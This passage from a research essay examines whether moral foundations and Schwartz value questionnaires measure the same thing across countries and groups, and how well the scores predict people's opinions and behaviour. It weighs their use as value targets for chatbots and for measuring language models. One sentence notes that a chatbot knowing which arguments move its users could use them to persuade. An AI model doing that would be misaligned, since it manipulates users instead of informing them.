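There is little other evidence on MFQ-1 outside the West, and most of it is unfavourable. In 2020, Atari, Graham and Dehghani compared Iran with the United States, and the questionnaire failed at all three levels. They also had trouble translating some items, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural". A 2026 review of personality and value questionnaires, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, covers nine articles on MFQ-1 and finds limited evidence for its structure outside Western societies.

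Groups within one country can differ in the same way. Davis and colleagues (2016) gave MFQ-1 to Black and White college students in the United States and examined each foundation separately. The loadings were equal across groups, but the intercepts were not. A developer who used average scores to build separate targets for Black and White Americans would face the same problem as one building targets for France and Switzerland.

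De Buck and Pauwels found a comparability problem even between men and women among their Ghent students. A significance test rejected equal loadings on the short form, so they didn't test the intercepts. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because with almost 1,500 people such a test picks up small differences, and the CFI rose from .702 to .720 when they forced the loadings to be equal. The more serious problem is that their model fitted neither sex well.

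The best results for MFQ-1 come from Sweden, where researchers gave the full questionnaire to a representative sample of 2,282 adults and compared groups by sex, age, education, income, religiosity, party and left–right position. The questionnaire mostly passed all three levels. The main exceptions were the people with the lowest incomes and the least education, whose answers didn't fit the common structure well. These groups were small (120 and 149 people, respectively), but they are the people a national average is most likely to misrepresent without anyone noticing.

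A smaller group of 607 Swedes also answered questions about liberty. When the researchers treated liberty as one concern, people on the left, in the centre and on the right had different intercepts, and the CFI fell by about .03. When they separated freedom from government from freedom in one's way of life, the CFI fell by only .008. So an intercept can differ between groups because an axis merges two concerns. People on the left and right may care equally about liberty overall but agree with different liberty items.

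### How MFQ-2 handles the problem

Atari and colleagues designed MFQ-2 with these failures in mind. They dropped questions asking how relevant a concern was, tested candidate items in India, Iran, Ecuador and China as well as the United States, and had independent bilingual researchers check the translations. In the 19-country study, the six-factor model with the same structure in every country had a CFI of .896. They call this strong evidence for a common structure. The model ran in all 19 countries, but its CFI is below .95, so "reasonable evidence" would be fairer.

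They then applied a newer technique, alignment, to the loadings and intercepts. The older test requires each item's intercept to be the same in every country, and with 19 countries and 36 items some will always differ. Alignment instead estimates the national averages that leave as few differences as possible.

The method begins by fitting the model to each country separately, with the average trait set to 0 in every country. This fits the answers as well as the six-factor structure allows, but it pushes all differences between countries into the intercepts. Raising one country's average trait and lowering its intercepts to compensate doesn't change the fit. As with rotation, many solutions fit equally well, so the method needs another criterion to choose between them. It favors averages that produce a few large differences in the intercepts and many tiny ones, rather than many medium-sized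 ones.

In the loyalty example, if every loading is 1 and both countries have the same average loyalty, the six intercept gaps are 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If the first country is instead 0.3 more loyal, every item has a gap of 0.3, upward for three items and downward for the other three. Alignment adds up a penalty that grows roughly with the square root of each gap, so it penalizes medium gaps relatively heavily. The total penalty is 3 × √0.6, or about 2.3, for the first solution and 6 × √0.3, or about 3.3, for the second. Alignment therefore selects the first solution, which removes the spurious difference of 0.3 in the raw scores.

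A third solution has the same penalty, 2.3. In it, the first country is 0.6 more loyal, and the three items that looked normal now appear to have shifted. When half of the items have shifted, alignment can't identify which half. If only two of the six had shifted, the true solution would have a penalty of about 1.5 and the alternative 3.1, so alignment would choose the true one. The method therefore works when most items are fair, and a researcher has to assume that they are.

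Each foundation in the 19-country study has 114 intercepts, six per country. The method's developers suggested that up to 25% of these may differ before comparisons become unreliable.

| Foundation | Intercepts that differ | Number out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | 6 |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | 13 |
| Authority | 16.7% | 19 |
| Equality | 21.9% | 25 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | 28 |
| Purity | 39.5% | 45 |

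The loadings are much better behaved. None differ on the first five foundations, and 2.6% differ on purity.

Atari and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare countries on every foundation except purity, where they advise caution. Loyalty stays within the 25% limit by a single intercept, since 29 out of 114 would be 25.4%. That limit is a rule of thumb, and 28 differs little from 29. Care scores are much more comparable across countries than purity scores. Loyalty and equality are close enough to the limit that small national differences on them deserve suspicion.

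A second measure, the share of variation in intercepts between countries that comes from real differences in the traits, is more favourable. It ranges from .989 for purity to .999 for care, where 1 is ideal. This suggests that many of the differing intercepts differ only slightly. But neither measure shows whether two particular countries can be compared, since the 28 differing loyalty intercepts, for example, could include several from Switzerland or none.

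All six purity items had an unusual intercept in Argentina, and four did in Chile. The item about treating the body as a temple with something sacred inside had an unusual intercept in 10 of the 19 countries. Over the whole sample, this item loaded only .21 on purity and .37 on authority, so it measured purity poorly. Wild and colleagues also cite a classification that distinguishes nine meanings of purity. If people in some countries think mainly of sex and people in others think of food, religion or pollution, the Swedish result for liberty suggests that intercepts would be uneven.

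The published national averages also appear to be plain averages of the answers, since they are on the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale. If so, a developer who copies 3.86 and 3.58 gets none of the benefit of alignment.

### Japan's low scores

Japan has the lowest average of the 19 countries on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty and authority. It scores 2.67 on authority, and the next lowest country, New Zealand, scores 3.48. Egypt has the highest average on every foundation except authority, where it comes just behind Nigeria.

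Japanese respondents scored lower than people in 18 other countries on concern for suffering, equal incomes, merit, their community and their elders. It seems more likely that they are less inclined to say that anything describes them "extremely well" than that they really care less about all five. Psychologists call such a habit a response style. Because it shifts all the answers in the same direction, invariance tests and alignment can't detect it, and the shift is counted as a real difference in the traits.

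The usual remedy is centring, which Schwartz recommends for his own scores and which means subtracting each person's average answer. Researchers apply it to the values data in the European Social Survey, for example in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*. The same subtraction works on the national averages in MFQ-2, where the average to subtract, taken over the six foundations, is 2.73 for Japan, 3.22 for New Zealand and 4.18 for Egypt.

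| Foundation | Japan | New Zealand | Egypt | Japan, centred | New Zealand, centred | Egypt, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.03 | 3.84 | 4.38 | +0.30 | +0.62 | +0.20 |
| Equality | 2.27 | 2.61 | 3.56 | −0.46 | −0.61 | −0.62 |
| Proportionality | 3.14 | 3.61 | 4.37 | +0.41 | +0.39 | +0.19 |
| Loyalty | 2.66 | 3.22 | 4.42 | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.24 |
| Authority | 2.67 | 3.48 | 4.18 | −0.06 | +0.26 | 0.00 |
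| Purity | 2.63 | 2.58 | 4.19 | −0.10 | −0.64 | +0.01 |

After centring, Japan looks like a country that puts merit first and equal incomes last, rather than one that is indifferent to everything. Centring also brings the French and Swiss scores closer together. The French sample scored higher than the Swiss on every foundation except equality, and centring reduces the loyalty gap from 0.28 to 0.09.

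The last row shows the drawback of centring. Egypt and Japan are 1.56 points apart on purity before centring and 0.11 points apart after it. If the whole difference in level is response style, the centred figure is right, and purity ranks about the same among Egyptians' moral concerns as it does among Japanese people's. If Egyptians really are stricter about most moral questions, centring has removed a real difference, and a chatbot with the centred target would be too relaxed for Egyptian users. To tell which is true, researchers would need evidence beyond the survey answers, such as what people in each country do or how they judge the same concrete cases.

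Centred scores also depend on which other foundations or values are measured. If purity were left out, New Zealand's average would rise to 3.35 and its centred care score would fall from +0.62 to +0.49, even with the same answers. This matters more for the moral foundations, whose number is still disputed, than for Schwartz's values, which he intended to cover the whole range of basic motivations.

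Centring, which subtracts each respondent's overall average from their scores, does not correct problems with individual items. If a respondent takes "loyalty" to mean party discipline and rates those items lower as a result, most of that error will remain after centring.

### Newer tests of MFQ-2

The 2023 study came from the team that wrote the questionnaire, so independent tests are valuable. Wild and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana, who had completed MFQ-2 on paper in English in 2022. The six-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of .980.

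This is less impressive than it looks, because a model with a single factor for all 36 items also passed the usual standard, at .956, so the index clearly didn't discriminate much here. The gap between the two models still favours six foundations, but the individualizing and binding clusters correlated at .97, so they were practically the same for these students.

Some of the scales were also unreliable. Reliability measures how closely the items of a scale agree with one another, and .70 is a common minimum. Care reached .74, but equality, proportionality and purity were at .67, .66 and .58. *The immorality of too much money* (2025), which used MFQ-2 in 20 countries, also found low reliability for purity in Argentina and Belgium (.68 in both).

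MFQ-2 worked the same way for men and women in the Ghanaian sample, at every level of measurement invariance up to equal error variances. The small gap in care scores, 4.29 for women and 4.12 for men, is therefore probably not an artefact of the questionnaire. Wild and colleagues only had data from Ghana, so they couldn't test whether a 4.3 on authority there is equivalent to a 4.3 in another country.

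Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) describe a planned German study in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, but have no results yet. They committed to their criteria before collecting any data. They aim to recruit about 1,200 people, find the best model on half of the sample and confirm it on the other half. They will accept the six factors only if the CFI is above .95, and will also test a seven-factor model that separates loyalty to a group from loyalty to one's country. They expect that loyalty and purity may cause problems in a secular country.

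Musa and colleagues plan to use a seven-point answer scale, while the 19-country study used five points, which would make comparisons harder. A German average of 4.5 out of 7 has no exact equivalent on a scale from 1 to 5, and stretching one scale to match the other assumes that people spread their answers over seven options just as they would over five. If they keep the seven points, even excellent German results might not belong in the same table as the French and Swiss ones.

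The Moral Foundations Vignettes use concrete cases instead of general statements. Respondents read short scenes in which someone breaks a moral rule and judge how wrong it is. In a 2025 study, a polling agency gave a Spanish translation to 1,650 people in three countries, and the seven factors that the theory implies appeared only with a reduced set of scenes. Concrete cases may leave less room for response style than self-descriptions do, but this result suggests that they can also work differently than intended.

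### Schwartz's questionnaires

Schwartz's values have been tested across countries for longer, with a similar pattern of results. The questionnaires describe a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who wants others to admire what they do, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other nine values.

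According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, researchers who tested this version across countries could identify only seven values, after merging some neighbours on the circle. Davidov and colleagues found equal loadings for the seven merged values but unequal intercepts. So relationships between values and other attitudes are comparable across the survey's countries, but average scores may not be.

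This is awkward for a project like Value FULCRA, whose targets have ten entries, because the survey that would most naturally supply a French or Polish target doesn't cleanly separate all ten values. The survey is also hard to fix because it has only two portraits per value. If the two portraits for security show different gaps between France and Poland, nobody can tell from the answers which portrait is misleading.

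Answers are also coded in reverse, from 1 for "very much like me" to 6 for "not like me at all". A developer who forgot to reverse the raw scores would build a target with all ten values scored in the wrong direction.

The current questionnaire has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's finer list. Schwartz and Cieciuch's *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2022) tested it on 53,472 people in 32 languages. It reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of the groups and two others in most groups. This result is stronger than any available for the moral foundations, and the sample is more than ten times as large as the one in the 19-country study.

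Reliability doesn't guarantee equal intercepts, though. Ratings of three portraits can correlate perfectly within every country while people in one country rate all three half a point higher than equally motivated people elsewhere. Wide use of Schwartz's theory doesn't guarantee consistent results in every country either. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025) notes that researchers have applied the theory in more than 80 countries, but that attempts to validate it on Chinese samples have given inconsistent results.

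Some researchers now require only approximate equality between countries instead of exact equality, and the paper on 19 human values compares the two approaches. The approximate approach uses a Bayesian test that lets loadings and intercepts vary slightly between countries, as long as the differences stay close to zero. This is sensible, since a difference of 0.02 in an intercept can't do much harm. The researcher has to decide in advance how much variation counts as slight, and for a value target that limit should depend on the size of the national gap the developer wants to copy.

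### Which kinds of target survive

If a questionnaire's structure doesn't hold in a country, as with the short MFQ-1 in Nepal and Tanzania, a developer shouldn't use its scores there, even for targets within that country. A "purity" score would average answers that have little to do with one another. The developer could instead use fewer, broader dimensions or the individual questions.

If the structure holds but the loadings differ, the scores can still describe people within each country, provided that the scales are reliable there. But rules that connect the scores to something else don't transfer between countries. Suppose a company learns from American data that users who score one point higher on authority prefer more deferential advice about their parents. In a country where the authority items reflect the trait only half as strongly, a one-point difference in score represents twice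 as large a difference in the trait, so the American rule would give higher-scoring users there less deferential advice than they want.

Unequal intercepts are a smaller problem, because relationships between variables remain comparable, and so does a person's position among compatriots. A French user who scores 4.60 on loyalty is one standard deviation above the French average, and a Swiss user is in the same position at 4.43. The developer can give both models a target of +1 relative to the user's country without deciding whether the French are more loyal than the Swiss. (Models may not interpret "+1 on loyalty" as people do, but that is a separate problem.) This approach requires invariance within each country. The Swedish results suggest that this is often a fair assumption, but the differences between Black and White American students are a reason to check it.

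Correlations within a country depend even less on whether scores can be compared across countries. The Persian translation of MFQ-1 failed every comparison with the American version, yet in an Iranian sample it still predicted belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories slightly better than a short personality test did alone when the two were combined.

Comparing country averages is the least reliable use of the scores, and how far to trust a comparison depends on the size of the gap. On purity, Egypt scores 4.19 and Ireland 2.51. Differences in the six items' intercepts could explain this gap only if they averaged 1.68, on a scale just four points wide. After centring, the gap is still 0.83. A developer can be fairly confident that purity matters more to the average Egyptian than to the average Irish person, even though purity has the worst invariance of the foundations, but shouldn't put much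 weight on the exact number. For France and Switzerland, the sensible choice is to give both models the same loyalty score until someone has checked the six items one by one.

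## How much moral disagreement the scores capture

Even if psychologists could make a 4.5 on care mean the same thing in Lagos and Lyon, two people with that score could still disagree about abortion, eating meat or euthanasia. This is the core of Sorensen and colleagues' warning about flattening. The concern is more basic than problems of translation because it also applies to two neighbours who read the questionnaire the same way.

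The argument runs as follows:

1. A score records how strongly somebody endorses a general concern, such as preventing suffering.
2. A verdict on a particular case depends on that concern and on other things, such as beliefs about the facts.
3. People with the same score differ on those other things.
4. A model that knows only the scores treats these people alike, so it gives them the same answer to the same question.
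5. If they disagree about the case, the answer is wrong for at least one of them.

The logic is sound. What remains open is how much people with similar scores differ in practice.

### Where people with the same scores part ways

Some moral disagreements are about facts. Two people who both hate suffering may disagree about euthanasia because one believes that palliative care can control almost all pain at the end of life, while the other watched a parent die in pain despite it.

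Other moral disagreements are about who can be harmed. A strong concern about harm weighs against abortion if a ten-week fetus is someone who can be harmed, but otherwise it applies mostly to the pregnant woman.

People can also agree on the facts and on who counts but apply the same principle differently. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022), a conceptual analysis, describes two hypothetical people who each have to get their mother to hospital in an emergency. One speeds out of care for her, while the other keeps to the limit out of care for everyone else on the road. The same person might speed this year and drive slowly next year, after nearly causing an accident.

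Finally, people weigh competing concerns differently from case to case. Van den Berg and colleagues describe a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty and would refuse to issue a friend's permit without due procedure, but who would not toss a coin to decide whether to save that friend or a stranger from drowning. This is a weaker objection to value vectors than the others. A fixed vector can produce both choices if the model multiplies each value by how much of it is at stake, because far more loyalty is at stake in a friend's life than in a friend's permit. But the vector doesn't contain the stakes, so the model has to estimate them, and people disagree about those too.

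### One care score, two verdicts

Marta and Ines answer the six care items in MFQ-2 identically, and both score 4.5. Each asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed chicken. Suppose they both multiply the chicken's suffering by how much a chicken counts compared with a human, subtract what the eater would lose by eating something else, and multiply the result by how much they care about harm. A positive total means eating the chicken is wrong. Let the suffering be 10 units and the eater's loss 1 unit.

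| | Marta | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Care score | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| How much a chicken counts (human = 1) | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Suffering, after weighting | 5 | 0.1 |
| Minus the eater's loss | 4 | −0.9 |
| Total | +18 | −4.05 |
| Verdict | Wrong | Fine |

The care score only multiplies the result, so it can make a verdict stronger or weaker but can't reverse it. Raising both women's care scores from 4.5 to 5 would move their totals further apart, to +20 and −4.5.

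A chatbot with a care target of 4.5 still needs a figure for how much a chicken counts, and it will take one from its training. A figure above 0.1 leads to Marta's verdict, and a lower one leads to Ines's. At 0.2, the chatbot tells both women that eating chicken is wrong. A regulator who inspected the target wouldn't see the figure that determined this answer, because the target doesn't include it.

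Marta and Ines are invented, and a defender of value vectors could say that real people who worry about chickens probably differ from those who don't on some other score, such as the separate one for concern about nature in Schwartz's finer list. The scores may therefore carry some indirect information about verdicts. The amount of that information limits how accurately a model that uses only the vector can predict verdicts. If 60% of the people with a certain vector think eating chicken is wrong, no rule based on the vector alone can be right about more than 60% of them.

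Researchers usually report this kind of information as a share of variance explained, where 0% means that the scores are no help in predicting an outcome and 100% means that they predict it perfectly. The square root of the share is the correlation r between the prediction and the outcome. If both follow a bell curve, a guess based on the scores puts a person on the correct side of the midpoint with probability

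1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Scores that explain 4% of the variance (r = .2) predict correctly 56% of the time, and scores that explain 25% (r = .5) do so 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Real answers don't follow perfect bell curves, so these conversions are rough.

### Predicting what people do

Van den Berg and colleagues expected general values to predict behaviour poorly. They adapted an established model of ethical decisions, in which a value affects what someone does only after four stages. The person has to notice that the value is relevant, judge which action it favours, intend to take that action even when it is inconvenient, and carry it out. Noticing can be hard, because a girl who screams while other children tease her may be frightened or having fun. Circumstances can interfere at any stage. For instance, people in a hurry are less likely to act on their principles.

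One of three Dutch studies combined surveys that 2,320 members of a national panel had answered, and tested whether people who scored high on care and fairness did more for others. It merged six MFQ-1 items into one score for both foundations. That score had no significant link with volunteering for humanitarian, environmental or religious organisations, nor with hours spent looking after someone informally (a standardized effect of 0.03, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one).

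These outcomes are imperfect tests. The hours people spend caring for a relative depend mostly on whether a relative is ill. The volunteering question included church work, which loyalty and purity might well predict, but the study used no items on the binding foundations.

In another study, students surveyed 1,396 people in May 2020, towards the end of the first Dutch lockdown. Respondents reported how well they followed the rules on hygiene, distance and visits to vulnerable people, and answered questions on four of the seven domains in Curry's cooperation questionnaire: group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness. The strongest link between a value and a rule was 0.15, for fairness and social distancing. Age had a stronger link with distancing, at 0.26. Adding the four values to gender, age and education explained another 1.3% to 2.7% of the variance, depending on the rule. On its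 own, explaining 2.7% of the variance corresponds to guessing right about 55% of the time.

These correlations are weak partly because the scales are short. The fairness items had a reliability of only .60 and the distancing items .61, and noisy measures make correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction would raise the strongest correlation from 0.15 to about 0.24, which would still explain only about 6% of the variance.

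The most informative of the three studies is about food. Its 2,379 panel members reported on how many of the past 28 days they had eaten chicken and how often they ate meat replacements such as tofu. The general care-and-fairness score had no link with eating chicken (0.01) and a very weak one with eating replacements (0.07). A score from six items about animals was more strongly linked to both, at −0.07 for chicken and 0.23 for replacements. For replacements, gender, age and education explained 4.7% of the variance. Adding the general score raised this to 5.2%, and adding the animal score raised it to 9.9%. Once the animal score was in the model, the general one no longer mattered.

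Two of the animal items are close to the questions that divide Marta and Ines. The claim that people exaggerate animals' feelings is about facts, and the claim that humans may use animals however they want is about who counts morally. The specific items probably predict better than the care score because they capture some of what it leaves out. They still leave about 90% of the variance unexplained, and price, taste and habit must account for much of that.

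These results fit the earlier research that van den Berg and colleagues reviewed. Where studies found a significant correlation between general moral values and a specific kind of moral behaviour, it didn't exceed .2 to .3, so the values explained at most 4% to 9% of the variance in that behaviour. The true figure may be lower, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a significant correlation.

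A 2024 Turkish study measured behaviour with money instead of self-reports. After excluding incomplete and unusual answers, the researchers analysed 1,099 adults who had completed MFQ-2 and played two economic games. In the public goods game, players decide how much to put into a common pool, which the organisers double and divide equally. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give to another. The total MFQ-2 score correlated .06 with contributions to the pool. Among the individual foundations, proportionality had the highest correlation with contributions, at .09, followed by care, at .08. Care also correlated .07 with giving in the dictator game. The total score on Curry's questionnaire had higher correlations, at .22 with contributions to the pool and .15 with giving in the dictator game.

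Yet MFQ-2 predicted outcomes better than Curry's questionnaire overall, explaining 12% of the variance on average, against 5%. These outcomes included religiosity, political ideology and performance on reasoning puzzles. MFQ-2 is better at predicting what people believe than how they share money. The games may also understate the link between values and behaviour, because only two participants, picked by lottery, had their decisions paid out to them and their partners, and participants knew that their own decisions probably wouldn't be.

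In a sample like the Turkish one, a vector of six foundation scores also holds little more information than a single score. The six scores were so closely correlated that the researchers settled on a model with one overall factor. When they sorted the participants into clusters, they got 533 people who scored high on every foundation and 566 who scored low on every foundation.

All this evidence understates how useful the scores are for setting a value target. A user who asks a chatbot for advice wants a verdict they would agree with, rather than a forecast of what they will do when they are tired or short of money. Attitudes and opinions are therefore a fairer test of the scores than intentions and actions, which often fall short of good values.

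### Predicting what people think

The highest figures come from Atari and colleagues, who developed MFQ-2. They used MFQ-1 and MFQ-2 to predict 30 other scores from the same people, including empathy, religiosity, disgust, authoritarianism and support for redistribution. MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variance on average and MFQ-1 explained 30%. MFQ-2 still explained more when they left out proportionality, so the improvement doesn't come only from having one more scale. At 37%, a guess about whether someone is above or below average on one of these scores would be right about 71% of the time.

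However, nearly all of these 30 outcomes are scores on other questionnaires about general attitudes. Someone who agrees that loyalty matters will probably also agree that they are a team player. Van den Berg and colleagues raise the same concern about research on values and behaviour, warning that when both measures are general self-descriptions, the correlation may only link two parts of a person's self-image.

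Some of the 37% also seems to come from people who agree with most statements. Preference for rewarding merit correlated .50 with proportionality, as one would expect, but it also correlated .50 with loyalty, .47 with purity and .42 with equality. It's hard to see why people who want equal incomes would also favor rewarding merit, unless some respondents tend to choose high numbers. Support for redistribution is the outcome closest to a policy question, and its correlation of .56 with equality means that equality explains 31% of its variance. That is a good result, but redistribution is also the easiest outcome to predict, because the equality items are themselves about money and incomes.

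The best-known evidence on specific issues is *Tracing the threads* (2012), by Sena Koleva and colleagues. In two studies of 24,739 people's views on 20 disputed issues in American politics, they found that the foundations predicted people's judgements even after controlling for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. In *The politics of disgust animated for the age of Trump*, Haidt likewise calls purity a powerful predictor of attitudes, even after accounting for where people stand from left to right.

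This comparison with ideology is the right one for anyone who builds value targets, because if answers to "how conservative are you?" predicted opinions as well as the five foundation scores did, a developer could replace the vector with a single slider. Koleva and colleagues' result is evidence that the vector adds something, but it may not add much. In a sample of 24,739 people, even a correlation of .013, which explains less than 0.02% of the variance, would be statistically significant.

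*Morality and politics* (Miles and Vaisey, 2015) gives a better idea of how much the scores capture. It used a nationally representative survey of 1,508 American adults to compare how well 19 moral measures from four theories, including the five foundations and Schwartz's ten values, predict political orientation, an average of self-rated conservatism and party affiliation. Together, the measures explained a third of the variation, more than basic demographic and religious measures did. This means a guess based on them about whether someone is more conservative than the typical American is right about 70% of the time.

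The best prediction used some measures from each theory, which suggests that a target made only of moral foundations, or only of Schwartz values, leaves out information in the other. The foundations' share should also be treated with caution because these respondents had not completed the foundations questionnaire, so Miles and Vaisey estimated their answers statistically from another national survey.

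Political orientation is also probably easier to predict than a position on one issue, because it sums up many opinions. For example, someone can support legal abortion and still be conservative overall.

Even the link between foundations and politics is weaker than the early research implied. *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) pooled 89 samples with 33,804 people and compared them with 192,870 volunteers from YourMorals.org, a website that moral foundations researchers use for recruitment. The basic difference between liberals and conservatives held up, but the effects looked inflated among the website's volunteers, partly because they were more interested in politics. The effects also varied between countries and between White and Black respondents. In a plain-language summary for SPSP, Kivikangas reports that among Black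 and Hispanic people who weren't very interested in politics, liberals and conservatives didn't differ in their foundations.

A company that used data from such a website to learn how to infer opinions from foundation scores would therefore overestimate how much the scores reveal about other people's opinions. For a Hispanic user with little interest in politics, a high purity score may be no evidence of conservatism, but the company's model would treat it as strong evidence.

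### From groups to individuals

Kim and colleagues tested value vectors as a way to make language models predict opinions. They used OpinionQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and records how different groups answered. The test covered 22 groups, each defined by region, education, income, ideology, party, race, religion or sex.

They built a value profile for each group from 5% of the data. For each question, they scored every answer option on each value and averaged the scores, weighting each by the share of the group that chose that option. For example, if 70% of a group chose an answer that scored +4 on security and 30% chose one that scored −2, the group's security score would be 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2. They gave more weight to answers whose content was closer to the value, averaged over all the questions and put the scores on a common scale.

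Finally, they described the profile in a prompt and asked a language model to predict the group's most common answer to each question. For comparison, they used a prompt that only named the group, such as a religion or an income bracket.

| Model | Group name only | Value profile | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 56.6% | 59.1% | 2.5 |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% | 4.5 |
| GLM-4 | 56.8% | 59.1% | 2.3 |

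The gains are statistically reliable, and some are large. Accuracy rose from 44.5% to 57.4% for religious groups with Phi-4, and from 48.9% to 60.4% for racial groups with GLM-4. The profiles also outperformed an earlier method that steers the main model with separately trained models and scored between 39% and 48%.

Although the averages don't show it, profiles made both Phi-4 and GLM-4 worse at predicting the answers of regional and educational groups. For regions, GLM-4 fell from 62.5% to 58.7%. With Qwen3, profiles helped for all eight kinds of group, but the gain for ideological groups was only 0.2 points. Qwen3 apparently gets almost as much information from the word "conservative" or "liberal" as from the profile.

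It is also unclear how much the value dimensions contribute. Each group's profile came from 5% of its own answers to opinion questions, not from a psychological questionnaire, so any decent profile should help predict the group's other answers. The study didn't compare the profiles with a prompt containing the same 5% of answers in their original form, which would be needed to test whether translating them into values matters.

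We can learn even less about individuals from this result. Suppose every question has two options and 60% of a group choose the more common one. A model is then right for 60% of the members when it correctly predicts the group's most common answer, and for 40% when it doesn't. For Qwen3, using only the group's name would give 0.566 × 60% + 0.434 × 40% = 51.3% accuracy for individuals. With the profile, accuracy would be 51.8%, so the 2.5-point gain for groups becomes half a point for their members. Many OpinionQA questions have more than two options, so the real figures would differ, but the gain would shrink in much the same way.

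A group profile also hides differences among its members, because they all get the same vector. A profile built from one person's own answers might do much better. Kim and colleagues have not tried this on a large scale, which they list as a limitation. Until someone does, the evidence that value vectors help predict what an individual thinks about a particular case rests mainly on using answers to some questionnaires to predict answers to others.

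### A coarse map for coarse choices

The theory's defenders never promised a complete description of anyone's morality. Graham and colleagues wrote in 2011 that their map of the moral domain was "surely incomplete". They compared the foundations to continents and thought it quite possible that later research would show that one of them, like Eurasia, was really two. Atari and colleagues see their own division of fairness as that discovery. The 2013 chapter on the theory is subtitled "the pragmatic validity of moral pluralism", which means that people should judge the theory by what it is useful for. By that standard, the objection that two people with the same scores can disagree about euthanasia is true but not very damaging.

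The scores are more useful for describing a long run of choices than for predicting one. Suppose a value correlates .15, the strongest link in the Dutch studies, with each of 20 different acts, and the acts correlate .10 with one another. The value then correlates about .39 (3/√58) with the total of all 20 acts. Single choices depend heavily on circumstances, whose effects partly cancel out over many choices. So a chatbot that matches its user's vector might suit that user fairly well over a year of conversations and still be wrong about a single case like the chicken.

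Scores may also be good enough for choosing emphasis and tone. A user who wants to leave the family business could hear first about the parents' expectations if authority matters a lot to them, or about their own happiness if it doesn't. In either case the chatbot could mention both and leave the decision to the user. To show how much emphasis can matter, Kivikangas cites a study by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, according to which liberals may have the best chance of convincing conservatives about the environment if they talk about the purity of the land. This is also uncomfortable, because a chatbot that knows which arguments move its users can use them to persuade.

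The flattening objection partly applies to emphasis too. Marta and Ines have the same care score, so a chatbot that relied on it would stress animal suffering to both. Marta would find this apt, but Ines would feel lectured. The score shows that harm matters to a user but not whose harm, and whose harm matters is the important question in many disputes.

A stronger defence of value vectors is that, though imperfect, they improve on current practice. A chatbot trained on average preferences gives everybody much the same answer, so it doesn't distinguish Marta from Ines, or either of them from people with different scores. A vector at least separates some of these people. This defence works as long as the developer doesn't overstate how well the chatbot matches a user's values. Users who believe that a chatbot shares their values may think less carefully before accepting its judgement on a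 difficult case, and the Dutch and Turkish studies suggest that such trust would often be misplaced.

The food study also suggests a fairly easy improvement. Adding six questions about animals roughly doubled the explained variance in how often people ate meat replacements. A chatbot could use a general vector for tone and ask a question or two about the issue before giving a verdict. For example, it could tell Marta from Ines just by asking how much a chicken's suffering counts.

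## Measuring a language model on the same dimensions

A developer who has picked a value target for a chatbot still has to measure the chatbot's current values. Researchers do this by giving the model a questionnaire written for people, asking it to judge short scenes, or scoring text it writes freely. All three methods nearly always produce numbers, even when those numbers are a poor measure of its values.

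### Reading the answer digits

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a Norwegian version of MFQ-1 to six open-weight models. When they first asked for a number from 1 to 6, NorMistral, a family of models built for Norwegian, replied in prose, and the smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, mostly repeated one digit.

So Andersen and Dichas read the models' probabilities instead. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. They took the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6, scaled them up to total 100%, and used the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities, as the answer. A model with 10% on 6, 60% on 5 and 30% on 4 scores 0.6 + 3.0 + 1.2 = 4.8. They didn't need to ask the same question many times, because the average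 answer would approach the same 4.8.

But scaling up the digits' probabilities can hide a non-answer. If a model is 99% likely to begin its reply with an ordinary word, the six digits share the remaining 1%, and after scaling they look like a normal response. NorMistral-7B answered "1" to almost everything until Andersen and Dichas ended each prompt with "Svar:" (Norwegian for "Answer:"), which makes a number the natural next token. They tried four such endings on two of the models. The ranking of the foundations stayed much the same, but the scores changed, so scores from studies with different prompts aren't directly comparable.

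### Six models and 1,282 Norwegians

The human comparison group was 1,282 Norwegian adults who answered the questionnaire in an online panel in 2021. Each foundation has six items, so scores range from 6 to 36.

The questionnaire also contains two control items, one that attentive people rate low and one they rate high. Andersen and Dichas counted a pass as 3 or less on the low item and 4 or more on the high one. Among the Norwegians, 92.2% passed, and a model had to pass with at least that probability. Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and a small version of Google's Gemma 4 met this threshold, while the two NorMistral models and Qwen2.5-1.5B did not. The exact threshold hardly matters, since no model's pass probability was ever between 37% and 94%.

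The three models that failed still scored close to the Norwegian average on every foundation. A program that gives every digit the same probability would too, because it scores 3.5 on each item and 21 on each foundation, whatever the items are about.

| Foundation | Norwegian average | Standard deviation | All digits equally likely | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | 4.2 | 21.0 | 34.7 |
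| Fairness | 27.0 | 3.8 | 21.0 | 34.7 |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 4.6 | 21.0 | 24.2 |
| Authority | 22.0 | 4.5 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Purity | 20.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 24.7 |

The program is closer to the Norwegians than Gemma 4 is on four of the five foundations, but it would pass the attention check only a quarter of the time.

### Distance from the average Norwegian

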